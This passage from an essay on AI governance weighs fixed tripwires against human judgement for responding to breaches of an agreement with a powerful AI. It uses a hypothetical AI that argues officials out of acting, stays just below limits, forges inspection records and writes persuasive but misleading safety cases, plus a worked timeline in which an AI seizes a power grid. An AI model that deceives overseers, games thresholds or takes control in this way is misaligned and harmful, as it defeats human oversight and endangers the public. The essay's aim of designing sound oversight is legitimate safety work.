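The best argument for a fixed line is that it leaves less to argue about during a breach. A government that has to decide each time gives the AI, a far better persuader, another chance to talk it out of acting. It also spends days on a decision it could have made before signing. A fixed line lets officials in different regions prepare for the same event, and it lets the AI predict a response that does not depend on the cabinet's mood.

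Judgement works better than a fixed limit when the evidence is of a kind nobody foresaw. A limit on undeclared chips would not be triggered by a single forged inspection record, which may be much more alarming than 25,000 undeclared chips. Judgement also makes it harder for the AI to stay safely just short of the limit. OpenAI now relies heavily on judgement. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes reviews at each stage of development and *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company has held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If a reviewer is not convinced, release is delayed even when no test result has crossed a limit.

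That advantage depends on reviewers being able to tell good arguments from bad ones. They may manage this with present models, but a superintelligence could write a safety case that no human could fault. In an agreement with such an AI, a fixed line is the safer trigger for the first steps of a response, and people can judge whether to go further. OpenAI has a small-scale version of this arrangement. When its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

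In the grid example, suppose that 12 of the reserve's 14 days go into assembling and restoring the manual controls, and the last two into taking over the grid and cutting the power. A fixed rule could start the preparations as soon as inspectors found a discrepancy, while engineers and ministers took the same 12 days as before to establish the cause and decide. If inspectors found the discrepancy within 5 days instead of 10, the whole response would take 5 + 12 + 2 = 19 days, just inside the deadline for an estimate uncertain by a factor of 2. The country would sometimes mobilise 3,000 people over a clerical error, but it could send them home, and the AI would gain nothing by keeping ministers undecided until day 17.
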